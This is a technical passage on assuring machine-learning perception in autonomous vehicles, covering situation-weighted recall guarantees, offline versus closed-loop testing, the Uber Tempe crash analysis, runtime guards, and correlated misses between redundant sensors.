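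The fourth assumption is also difficult to meet because it has to hold in every cell, including those without data. Dong and colleagues call it a strong assumption if the model has regions in which it fails badly. When there are more than two labels, it is also too weak to ensure that the vote picks the right one. With six labels, for example, random guessing is right 17% of the time. A model that is right 40% of the time in some cell but gives the same wrong label the other 60% beats random guessing, but the vote still picks the wrong label. Developers could pay people to label some of the empty cells, which would at least show how often the vote is wrong.

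Dong and colleagues concede that the sixth assumption, independence, is also hard to justify, but violating it is less serious. It affects the confidence limit around the estimate, while unrepresentative data or wrong labels can shift the estimate itself, and testing more cells wouldn't correct that shift.

### A separate guarantee for each situation

A coarser division of the operating domain needs fewer weights, which developers can obtain from weather records or driving logs. The division also makes the assumptions about conditions explicit. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) classifies the assumptions behind guarantees for machines controlled by software, and finds that safety guarantees mostly state assumptions about the system model and rarely about perception. Such guarantees become unreliable when conditions shift.

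*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into situations. For example, three yes-or-no features such as rain, high wind and darkness give eight situations. The sensor's contract contains assumptions about how probable each situation is and guarantees of how well the sensor performs in each. Weighting the individual guarantees by how often the situations occur gives an overall guarantee.

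The developers update both parts with field data, which they can collect in shadow mode, where the sensor runs in the car but doesn't affect its driving. When the situation is uncertain, they divide the evidence between the possibilities. For example, if rain is 80% probable and the detector misses a person, the count of misses goes up by 0.8 for rain and by 0.2 for dry weather. Somebody still has to establish that a person was there, by labelling recordings afterwards or using a better reference sensor.

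For each situation, the expected recall and its uncertainty are

recall = (found + 2 × prior) / (found + missed + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (found + missed + 2)

where the prior is the recall expected before any data come in, normally 0.5.

Herd and colleagues tried this with YOLOv12 on labelled street scenes from BDD100K. The results for people were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
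|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure of 65.3% does not show the poor result in fog. The overall guarantee is also 65.3%, because the same images supply both the recalls and the weights, but its variance is 21 times that of the pooled figure, about what one would get from 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The weights matter when the car drives somewhere with a different mix of conditions. If it met half its pedestrians on clear days, 40% on rainy nights and 10% in fog at dawn or dusk, its recall would be about 58%.

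Herd and colleagues cite fog as a case where recall looks adequate but there is little evidence for it. Their own figures, however, suggest that recall in fog is below 65%. If it were 65%, the chance of finding at most 5 of 22 people would be about 1 in 16,000. The main doubt is whether the 22 observations are independent, because several people may appear in the same image.

With even less data, the result depends mostly on the prior. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula gives an expected recall of 33% with a prior of 0.5, but 7% with a prior of 0.1 and 60% with a prior of 0.9. Herd and colleagues rightly regard such a result as a signal to collect more data. A system case that used it would be relying on little more than someone's opinion of the detector.

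The method is also sensitive to mistakes about the situation. If 1% of the clear-day observations are mistakenly counted as fog, that adds about 42 people to the fog data, most of whom the detector found, and the expected recall in fog rises from 25% to 51%. By Herd and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty in fog also falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate is wrong but appears more certain. They conclude from a similar experiment, however, that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and don't cause overconfidence.

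### Rare conditions and a narrower domain

Only 17 of the 24,650 people, or about 7 in 10,000, were missed in fog at dawn or dusk. These misses hardly matter while the detector misses 35% of people overall. But if developers reduced misses in all other situations combined to 1 in 10,000 people, fog at dawn or dusk would account for seven of every eight misses. As the sensor improves in ordinary conditions, the system case depends more on conditions for which there are few data.

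Defining situations more finely makes the shortage of data worse. Ten features with three levels each give 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the BDD100K test. Coarser situations have more data but can hide differences, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge with the example of dark clothing at night. They suggest models in which related situations share evidence, which reduces the data needed, provided the situations are alike.

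Developers can also deliberately collect data in rare conditions, since they can apply the weights afterwards. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 1% of people in fog, they need about 300 independent encounters in fog without a miss. If they drove at random and met fog as rarely as in BDD100K, they would need to pass about 336,000 people to get 300 encounters in fog.

If the evidence is still too weak, they can exclude fog from the operating domain, as the team that applied ISCaP to camera images did with its two unreliable groups of images. This is often the most practical answer, because it replaces a claim about detection in fog with a claim about recognising fog and stopping safely. The new claim also needs evidence. If the car recognised fog nine times out of ten, the misses in fog would fall from 7 to about 0.7 in 10,000 encounters, assuming that the fog it failed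 to recognise was no harder for the detector than the rest. That would still be most of the misses allowed by a target of 1 in 10,000. Fog can also set in during a journey, when the car may have nowhere safe to stop.

Excluding conditions works only for conditions that someone has thought of. Herd and colleagues note that their overall guarantee assumes a complete list of situations and does not account for any that nobody has encountered or imagined.

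### When the profile changes

An operational profile can change after the car goes on sale. The operator may add a city or a night service, and the seasons change the light and people's clothing. A software update that makes the car stay farther from other cars also changes what its camera records.

If only the mix of conditions changes, developers can recalculate the failure rate without testing the detector again. If they know the mix only approximately, they can calculate a range. In the day-and-night example, if between 10% and 40% of pedestrians are encountered at night, the miss rate is between 7% and 13%. The miss rate can't exceed 25%, the rate for night, which is the worse condition. A claim based on the worst condition therefore holds for any mix, but it may be too pessimistic to be useful.

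A change in the detector's behaviour within a condition is more dangerous, because it can be hidden when old and new results are combined. If a detector missed 1% of people in its first 10,000 encounters and a scratched lens then raised the rate to 5%, the combined figure after another 1,000 encounters would be only 1.4%. Herd and colleagues list this as a limitation of CUBICS, which weights old and new observations equally, and propose giving old ones less weight in future versions. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the profile continuously during operation and adding a way to detect sudden changes.

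Discounting older results makes the claim more current but leaves less evidence to support it. If developers count only the latest 1,000 encounters and find no misses, the lowest limit on the miss rate they can claim with 95% confidence is about 3 in 1,000. To claim a limit of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30 times as many encounters without a miss, and they would have to show that nothing important had changed since the first of them.

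## How well sensor scores predict system behaviour

Even if a detector's error rates hold in the conditions of use, they predict the crash rate only if the tracker, planner and brakes respond to the errors as the developers assume. A test on recorded images can't check this, because the recording stays the same whatever the detector reports.

### What a recording leaves out

When a neural network steers a car directly from camera images, each turn shifts the camera's view, and the network has to steer from the new view. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) describe this feedback in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. Engineers call a test that includes it a closed-loop test. In a recording, the next image comes from the path the original driver took, so a steering error affects only its own frame.

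If a network points a car 1° away from the direction of the lane, the car drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres for every 10 metres it travels. A network that detects from the next images that the car is off-centre steers back, and the error does no harm. A network trained only on images from cars in the middle of the lane may not detect this, and the car could be 1.7 metres off course after 100 metres. A test on recorded images gives both networks the same score for the first frame.

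A pedestrian detector's output affects the images it receives later, mainly by changing the car's distance from the pedestrian. A missed detection delays braking, so the car is closer in the next frame than it would have been. The pedestrian fills more of the image and is probably easier to detect, but the car has less room to stop. If the driver braked in good time when the test data was recorded, the data contains no images of a fast approach at close range.

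### TaxiNet: from a table of errors to a taxiway

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system keeps an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates the plane's position and heading from a camera image, and a controller steers accordingly. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates how often the network's errors would take the plane off the taxiway. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities, which makes the whole system simple enough to analyse exactly.

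They divided positions into five groups (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and headings into three. They then compared the network's estimates with the truth on 11,108 images. For headings, the results were:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

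A second table does the same for position. When the plane is on the centre line, the network places it there 84.2% of the time, on the left 1.0% and on the right 14.8%.

The next step is to combine these probabilities with the controller's rules. For a plane that is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the right action is to do nothing. The controller turns right if it reads "centre, heading left", or if it reads "left" with a heading that is straight or left. The probability of a wrong turn to the right is therefore

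0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 ≈ 0.27.

The same method gives a 12% probability that the plane turns left and a 61% probability that it carries straight on. A simple model of the plane's movement then gives its new position and heading, and the calculation repeats from there. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end with the plane more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned by more than 35°.

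Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard. It checks the activity of certain neurons for patterns that accompanied large errors on other images. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops trying after ten failures in a row. The guard rejected 18% of the images. On the rest, the network's accuracy was 65.8% for position, up from 62.4%, and 76% for heading, up from 70%.

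The paper plots the probabilities of failure without printing them, but it includes the model's code. Working through the model gives approximately these probabilities of leaving the taxiway, for a plane that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead:

| Moves | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 7% | 4% |
| 29 | 21% | 14% |

The probability of turning too far over 29 moves also falls, from about a quarter to 13%. A gain of a few percentage points in accuracy cuts departures from the taxiway by a third and excessive turns by about half.

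Accuracy is a poor guide to where the plane leaves the taxiway. In the model, about 99% of departures are on the right, even though the network recognises a position slightly to the right of the centre line 66% of the time and one slightly to the left only 37% of the time. The network often misreads a straight heading as a left one, so the controller keeps turning the plane to the right. On the left side of the taxiway, these turns bring the plane back towards the centre.

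The model assumes that the images are representative and that each reading is independent of the last, given the plane's true position and heading. The independence assumption is especially favourable to the guard. If the guard rejects 18% of images independently, it rejects ten in a row about once in 30 million attempts. But if it rejects an image because of a shadow on the taxiway, it will probably reject the next image too. The model also assumes that the plane stays still while the camera takes another image.

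The error probabilities are uncertain. The network never placed the plane on the right in the 398 images taken from the far left, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, but only for three moves, because longer runs exceeded their two-hour limit.

### The same network in the dark

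Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and built a separate error table for each. The network read the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability of straying too far from the centre line in 40 time steps:

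| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

These are worst cases, assuming a probability of at least 90% that the plane starts in the centre and pointing straight. In the dark, the network misreads the heading about five times as often, but the probability of failure is 18 times as high. A single misreading is often harmless because the plane can recover at the next correct reading. When misreadings are frequent, the plane may move further off course before a correct reading arrives.

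The pooled figure is close to the results for journeys with a change of light, but it is ten times too high for a journey entirely in bright light and little more than half the correct figure for one entirely in the dark. With the same network, the failure probability in bright light rises from 3.0% to 21.5% if the plane is likely to start on the far right of the taxiway.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for journeys on which nobody knows the order of light and dark stretches. Developers choose a condition on where the plane is likely to be when a stretch begins. They must show that the probability of failure in any one stretch is at most ε, and that the planes that haven't failed still satisfy the condition afterwards. The probability of failure in *k* stretches is then at most

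1 − (1 − ε)^k.

If ε were 1%, the limit for ten stretches would be 9.6%. This gives developers a usable contract between the sensor and the rest of the system, but only for the controller and movement model in the analysis. If they change the controller, they have to recalculate ε.

### Recorded errors and actual driving

Other researchers have compared networks' scores on recorded data with their driving in a simulator. These experiments provide direct evidence about feedback, but only indirect evidence about a pedestrian detector, because most of the networks choose a steering angle or a path instead of listing objects.

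Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 driving models, varying the amount of training data, the network's depth and other features. They measured each model's steering error on recorded drives, then had it drive to 25 destinations in the CARLA simulator. In a town and weather that were new to the models, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success was only 0.39 in absolute value, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

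Two of the models had the same squared error of 0.0066 in the new town, but one reached its destination in 4% of the trials and the other in 56%. A lower error sometimes went with worse driving. In the training town, a model trained on 5 hours of driving had a lower error than one trained on 25 hours, but it succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 76% for the model trained on 25 hours.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from two cameras pointing 30° to the left and right. These images resemble what a car sees after it has strayed from its path, so they test whether the network can recover. Changing the error measure to how often the steering error exceeded a tenth of the correct angle also helped, giving a correlation of 0.64. In 12 comparisons between variants of a model, the variant that scored best on this measure also drove best ten times, compared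 with six times for squared error.

Codevilla and colleagues calculated the correlations after discarding the half of the models that scored worst on recorded data. This focuses on models that someone might use, but narrowing the range of scores usually lowers a correlation. Their figures therefore probably understate how well a test on recorded data separates a hopeless model from a decent one.

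*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 newer model variants on 36 longer routes, again in CARLA. Its main measure of driving combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. The two best error measures from 2018 did worse than before, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.22. The models, routes and measure of driving had all changed, so the experiment can't isolate the cause, but it shows that a score computed on recorded data and validated in one setting may fail in another.

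Aich and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in frames where the network was uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the network several times with random parts switched off and measured how much its answers varied. When they used several separately trained networks instead, the correlation rose to 0.80. They also tested their measure on small robot vehicles in the real world. It did best in staged encounters with traffic lights and obstacles, but on longer routes a plain average of steering and speed errors predicted the overall driving score better.

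A high correlation would show that models with smaller recorded errors tend to drive better, but a system case needs a figure for how often a particular model will crash. Developers can't get that figure from the correlation, because every model in the comparison could be dangerous.

### What a pass and a fail are worth

Ul Haq and colleagues compared recorded and closed-loop tests of two steering networks in 50 simulated scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. A network passed the recorded test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The two tests disagreed in 44% of scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. In every disagreement, the network passed the recorded test and failed the closed-loop one. In one scenario, one network's steering error was below 1° in every image,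 but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres off-centre.

A larger study by the same group, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), used 90 scenarios and added a third network. Offline and online test results disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of scenarios for the three networks.

| Network | Passed recorded test | Share of these that failed in motion | Share of all 90 that failed in motion |
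|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 75% | 84% |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 76% | 80% |
| Komanda | 66 | 80% | 84% |

Passing the recorded test barely changed the chance of failing in motion. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidential weight, where 0 means the evidence is worthless, a pass scores 0.28 for Autumn, 0.12 for Chauffeur and 0.14 for Komanda. A failure is much more informative, since 74 of the 76 failures in the recorded test were also failures in motion, and the other two were borderline cases on short roads.

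The threshold of 2.5° explains part of this. The group derived it by assuming that a car travelling at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds drifts in a straight line at that angle, which takes it about a metre off course. But a constant error in the front-wheel angle makes the car follow a curve. With 2.7 metres between its front and rear wheels, the car would be about 4 metres off course after the same time, and an error of 0.6° would take it one metre off course. A stricter threshold would turn some of the misleading passes into fails. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the threshold in the first study did not change their conclusion.

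Scores on recorded data can also be too pessimistic. Most of the objects that detectors missed in the nuScenes analysis by Kaul and colleagues never required more than gentle braking. TaxiNet recognised positions on the left poorly, but this rarely took the aircraft off the taxiway. A score is most useful when developers have already shown how the errors it measures affect the system, and when the recordings include the situations that those errors would create. Without both, a good score provides little assurance, although a bad one is still worth investigating.

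This view has become common among researchers. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls tests of the model alone "ineffective in production", because nobody can anticipate how small prediction errors lead to a failure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to vehicles that use large general-purpose models, where information can be lost between perception, reasoning and action. It is a research agenda and adds no new measurements. The gap between benchmark scores and driving performance in these newer systems still largely has to be measured by experiment.

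### Judging detections by the plan

If the planner determines which errors matter, developers can use it to score the detector. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a score of this kind for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. The planner runs twice on each recorded scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects. Each time it assigns probabilities to the places where the car might go next. The score measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

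Σ P(place | true objects) × ln [P(place | true objects) / P(place | detected objects)]

Suppose that, given the true objects, the planner has a 90% probability of stopping and a 10% probability of driving on. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the probability of stopping falls to 20%, the planner-based score is about 1.15. If it misses a parked car behind the vehicle and the probabilities don't change, the score is 0. Each error would count as one miss in recall. When people judged which detection errors were worse, they agreed with the planner-based score significantly more often than with the usual scores.

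Such a score describes the detector and the planner together. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another planner-based score, warns that results can change with the planner and that developers should compare only scores computed with the same planner. Developers also need to validate the planner first, because if it ignores cyclists, the score won't change when the detector misses one. A supplier that sells the same detector to two carmakers with different planners would need two scores, and either score could become obsolete when the carmaker updates its planner.

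The comparison also still uses a recording. It shows that an error changes the plan at one moment, but the car never follows the changed plan, so errors can't accumulate. Some newer methods simulate the next few seconds from each recorded scene and check for collisions, but the other road users don't react to the car. Aich and colleagues tested one such score in CARLA, and it predicted driving less well than their uncertainty-weighted measure.

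### The Tempe crash

In the Uber crash described earlier, in Tempe, Arizona, the woman was pushing her bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The car detected her well before it would have had to brake. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs what happened next from the car's data.

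| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
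| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changes in classification were dangerous because of how the system predicted paths. It normally used an object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. The system therefore kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving steadily across the road. The label "bicycle" was arguably half right, but it led the system to expect her to travel along the lane.

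The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). The system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and increased it by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the system still predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

The car recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 22 metres away. The system then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the human operator to act, but it did not alert her when that second began. Uber had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, so a weakness in precision had led to a design that made late recognition more dangerous.

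After that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the braking limits. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres from its speed when the delay began. Brakes take time to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

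Several favourable claims about the components could have been true that night:

- The lidar detects objects at more than twice the car's stopping distance. It registered her from about 100 metres away.
- The system keeps track of an object until the car reaches it. It did, although it never classified her as a pedestrian.
- The sensors work without faults. The system reported none.
- The detector recognises nearly all pedestrians at crossings. She wasn't at one, and NTSB found that the design did not consider jaywalkers.
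- The braking delay works as specified. It did, and it used up most of the remaining time.

A recall test that checked object classes would have recorded errors, but it wouldn't have shown that each change of class erased her movement history. The same errors might have been harmless with a tracker that kept the history. The useful sensor requirement for this car would have limited how often an object's class could change during an approach. Alternatively, the developers could have changed the tracker so that this requirement was unnecessary.

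The system case also relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. The NTSB named as the probable cause her failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

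After the crash, Uber changed how the system combined sensor data and predicted paths, so that an object kept its history when its class changed. It also allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The car would then have been about 76 metres from her and could have stopped with an average deceleration of 2.6 metres per second squared, well under half its permitted maximum.

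## Combining sensors and guards whose failures may coincide

Volvo's emergency braking would have acted as a guard for Uber's system in the Tempe crash, but it was switched off. The more often a guard or an extra sensor fails in the same situations as the sensor it backs up, the less it adds to the system case.

### Three kinds of guard and a recovery action

In their templates for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues surround the ML sensor with three kinds of guard:

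- An environment guard monitors the conditions in which the sensor works. A photocell that detects when the light is too poor to fly a drone is a simple example.
- A health guard monitors the state of the model, for instance by looking for unusual patterns of neuron activity, as TaxiNet's guard did.
- A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against limits, such as a maximum speed that drops in bad weather.

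When a guard detects a violation, a recovery function takes over. It may correct the vehicle's course, slow or temporarily stop the vehicle, or end the mission. Conventional software carries out the recovery, so engineers can assure it by established methods.

The system claim is that the sensor, guards and recovery together have the required property. A side claim must show that the combination is sufficient, and Bloomfield and colleagues place most of the difficult reasoning there. As a rough illustration, suppose a sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the guards catch 95% of these misses, and the recovery succeeds in 98% of the cases they catch. About 7% of the misses remain dangerous, which is about 1 pedestrian in 14,500.

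The 95% has to be a share of the sensor's actual misses. A guard that recognises 95% of foggy scenes may catch a much smaller share of the misses if the detector also misses people in clear weather. If the guards catch only half of the misses, the rate of uncaught misses is about 1 in 2,000.

Some guards depend on the model they monitor. One environment guard in the templates is a network that outputs a confidence value *c* with its prediction *P*. Training scores the mixture cP + (1 − c)T, where *T* is the correct answer, and penalises low confidence. If the network gives a real pedestrian a probability of 0.2, a confidence of 0.5 raises the scored prediction to 0.6. Training therefore favours low confidence on inputs that the network tends to get wrong. Because *c* isn't a probability, developers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the model changes.

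A health guard can instead alter the parts of an image that influenced the prediction most, and count how often the prediction stays the same. This exposes unstable predictions, but a network can make a stable but wrong prediction about an object unlike anything in its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a confidence value from inside the model offers enough diversity on its own. They also ask developers to check whether the sensor and guard share an input stream, since a frozen camera image could make both fail.

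### Why a guard can support a stronger claim

A guard that keeps a drone inside a block of airspace compares the drone's position with a boundary. Engineers can write down everything the guard must do, read its code and look for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this kind of understanding allows regulators to accept aircraft systems whose tolerable rate of catastrophic failure is about one in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Developers of a pedestrian detector, however, have mostly test results to rely on.

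The stronger claim is possible only if the guard's task is simpler than the sensor's. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask whether engineers can define a safe and useful operating region in terms that are easier to assure than the ML itself, and whether the guard can detect a departure from that region early enough to act. In their example, the guards use no ML.

A guard with a simpler task usually supports a narrower claim. The airspace guard doesn't stop the drone from hitting something inside its permitted block. Emergency braking addresses forward collisions, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which classifying 5.9 million crashes by human drivers took 37 categories. They also report that the American Automobile Association found current emergency-braking systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions.

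### Guards that trigger too often

An over-sensitive guard creates hazards of its own. Suppose a braking guard checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check per million. It then brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. If one in 1,000 of these stops causes a rear-end collision, a car averaging 30 mph has about 1.2 such crashes per million miles. That is more than half the lower human crash rate of 2 per million miles in the Dstl templates.

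Developers can make the guard less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. SMIRK's safety cage showed the same conflict when it suppressed correct detections of the construction worker. Bloomfield and colleagues list "overzealous guards" as a defeater and recommend analysing the trade-off early and for the whole system. One of their example claims is that satellite positioning removes 80% of false traffic-light detections, but a guard that relies too heavily on the map could also discard a real temporary light at roadworks.

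The main system and its guard can also respond differently to a harmless object. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a car's main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the guard, an emergency backup, detects an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard. The main system therefore has to take the guard's reaction into account when planning, and sometimes choose a worse manoeuvre because the best one would set off the brakes.

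### Two cameras and five sensors

The templates' claim that two cameras both miss only 2% of vehicles requires independent failures. If each camera misses a share *p* of vehicles and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the probability that both miss a vehicle is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

The correlation is 0 for independent misses and 1 if both cameras always miss the same vehicles. With p = 0.15 and r = 0.3, both cameras miss a vehicle with probability 0.0225 + 0.0383, or about 6.1%. The second camera still removes more than half of the misses, but the remaining rate is nearly three times the 2.25% expected if misses were independent.

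Correlation matters more as the sensors improve:

| Each sensor misses | Both miss, independent | Both miss, r = 0.01 | Both miss, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22,500 per million | 23,800 | 60,800 |
| 1% | 100 per million | 199 | 3,070 |
| 0.1% | 1 per million | 11 | 301 |

When both sensors are very good, adding the second reduces misses by a factor of at most about 1/r, where r is the correlation between their misses. This limit is about 100 when r is 0.01, but little more than 3 when r is 0.3.

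Sensors can have correlated misses without sharing any hardware or software. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of cars in clear weather and 30% in fog, and 2% of encounters happen in fog. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, they jointly miss about 1,900 cars per million. Multiplying their overall miss rates, about 1.6% each, would give about 250. Fog is a common cause, although it affects the two devices in physically different ways.

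For five independent sensors with a recall of 0.9 each, Bloomfield and colleagues say that a majority vote has a recall of 0.991. This is right, since the probability that at least three of the five detect an object is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991.

They give the same figure for precision, which is true only in a special case. Precision also depends on how often each sensor reports an object where there is none, and on how common objects are. Suppose the sensors judge a set of locations, and each has a recall and precision of 0.9:

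| Locations that contain an object | False alarms per empty location, one sensor | Precision of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.9999 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.991 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.926 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.900 |

The templates' precision figure of 0.991 holds if half of the locations contain an object. Most places on a road are empty, so the majority vote could have higher precision, provided that false alarms are independent. If one miss in ten and one false alarm in ten affect all five sensors at once, recall falls to 0.984. With objects in 10% of locations, precision falls to 0.990, and there are about 80 times as many false reports as there would be if false alarms were independent.

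Bloomfield and colleagues warn that sensors may all fail on an object missing from their training data. They are less worried about rain, because the errors it causes are unlikely to be consistent. The fog example suggests more caution about rain, since even inconsistent errors coincide more often when every sensor performs badly.

### Dependence between real detectors

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

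| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The correlation is lowest at close range, where a miss is usually most urgent. Even there, the two detectors jointly miss 1 object in 19, compared with 1 in 34 if their misses were independent. Distant objects are hard for both to detect, which explains part of the overall correlation. The benefit of a second sensor also depends on the object. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but 2.9% of trucks.

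These miss rates overstate the danger. An object counts as found only if the reported box overlaps the true one enough when viewed from above, so a car that a camera detector recognises but places at the wrong distance may count as missed. Many of the objects are also far away or partly hidden. The comparison is still more relevant than most, because it uses different sensors and labelled traffic scenes.

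The labels are essential because two sensors that both miss a pedestrian agree with each other. One of the templates' example claims is that road tests have shown sensor failures to be independent with 90% confidence, alongside a count of how often the detector disagrees with other sensors. That count would not include shared misses. In the data from Cao and colleagues, comparing the detectors would flag the 31.0% of objects that only one of them found, but not the 31.2% that both missed.

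Faults inside the car can also affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software can freeze or delay frames before the system combines the sensors' data. Bad weather can also combine with a worn or slightly displaced sensor. The symptoms may look like an ordinary cluttered street, so the system may accept them as objects, and a check designed for single faults may miss them. Public datasets probably contain few such cases.

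The errors of two networks that process the same kind of image may be more strongly correlated than those of a camera and a lidar. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, measured the correlation between networks' errors on simple image collections. For pairs of networks trained on the same data, it was about 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.74 on small photographs. Using separate training data lowered these figures to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the network's architecture or initial weights made almost no difference. Training networks to have uncorrelated errors was possible, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

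### Validating subsystems separately

If failures were nearly independent, developers would need far less driving data. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sets a target of one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. Testing directly whether a car meets this target would take more than a billion hours of driving, which is what 3.3 million American drivers do in a year. The paper proposes three subsystems that use different technologies. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority.

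The argument tolerates some dependence. It assumes that for any two subsystems,

P(both make a mistake) ≤ c × P(one does) × P(the other does),

where *c* is 1 if they are independent. A majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and there are three possible pairs. If each subsystem misses with probability at most *p*, the majority therefore misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to "ghosts", which are safe situations that the system treats as dangerous. The total is at most 6cp².

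With *c* = 1, each subsystem may then miss a danger once in about 77,000 hours and report a ghost equally often. Showing with 95% confidence that a subsystem meets either limit takes about 230,000 hours without that kind of mistake, rather than billions. With *c* = 10 it takes about 730,000 hours, because the required hours grow only with the square root of *c*.

Three subsystems are useful because two can't control both missed dangers and false alarms. If a car with two subsystems brakes when either detects danger, it rarely misses a danger but brakes for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both detect danger, it rarely brakes for a false alarm but misses every danger that either subsystem misses.

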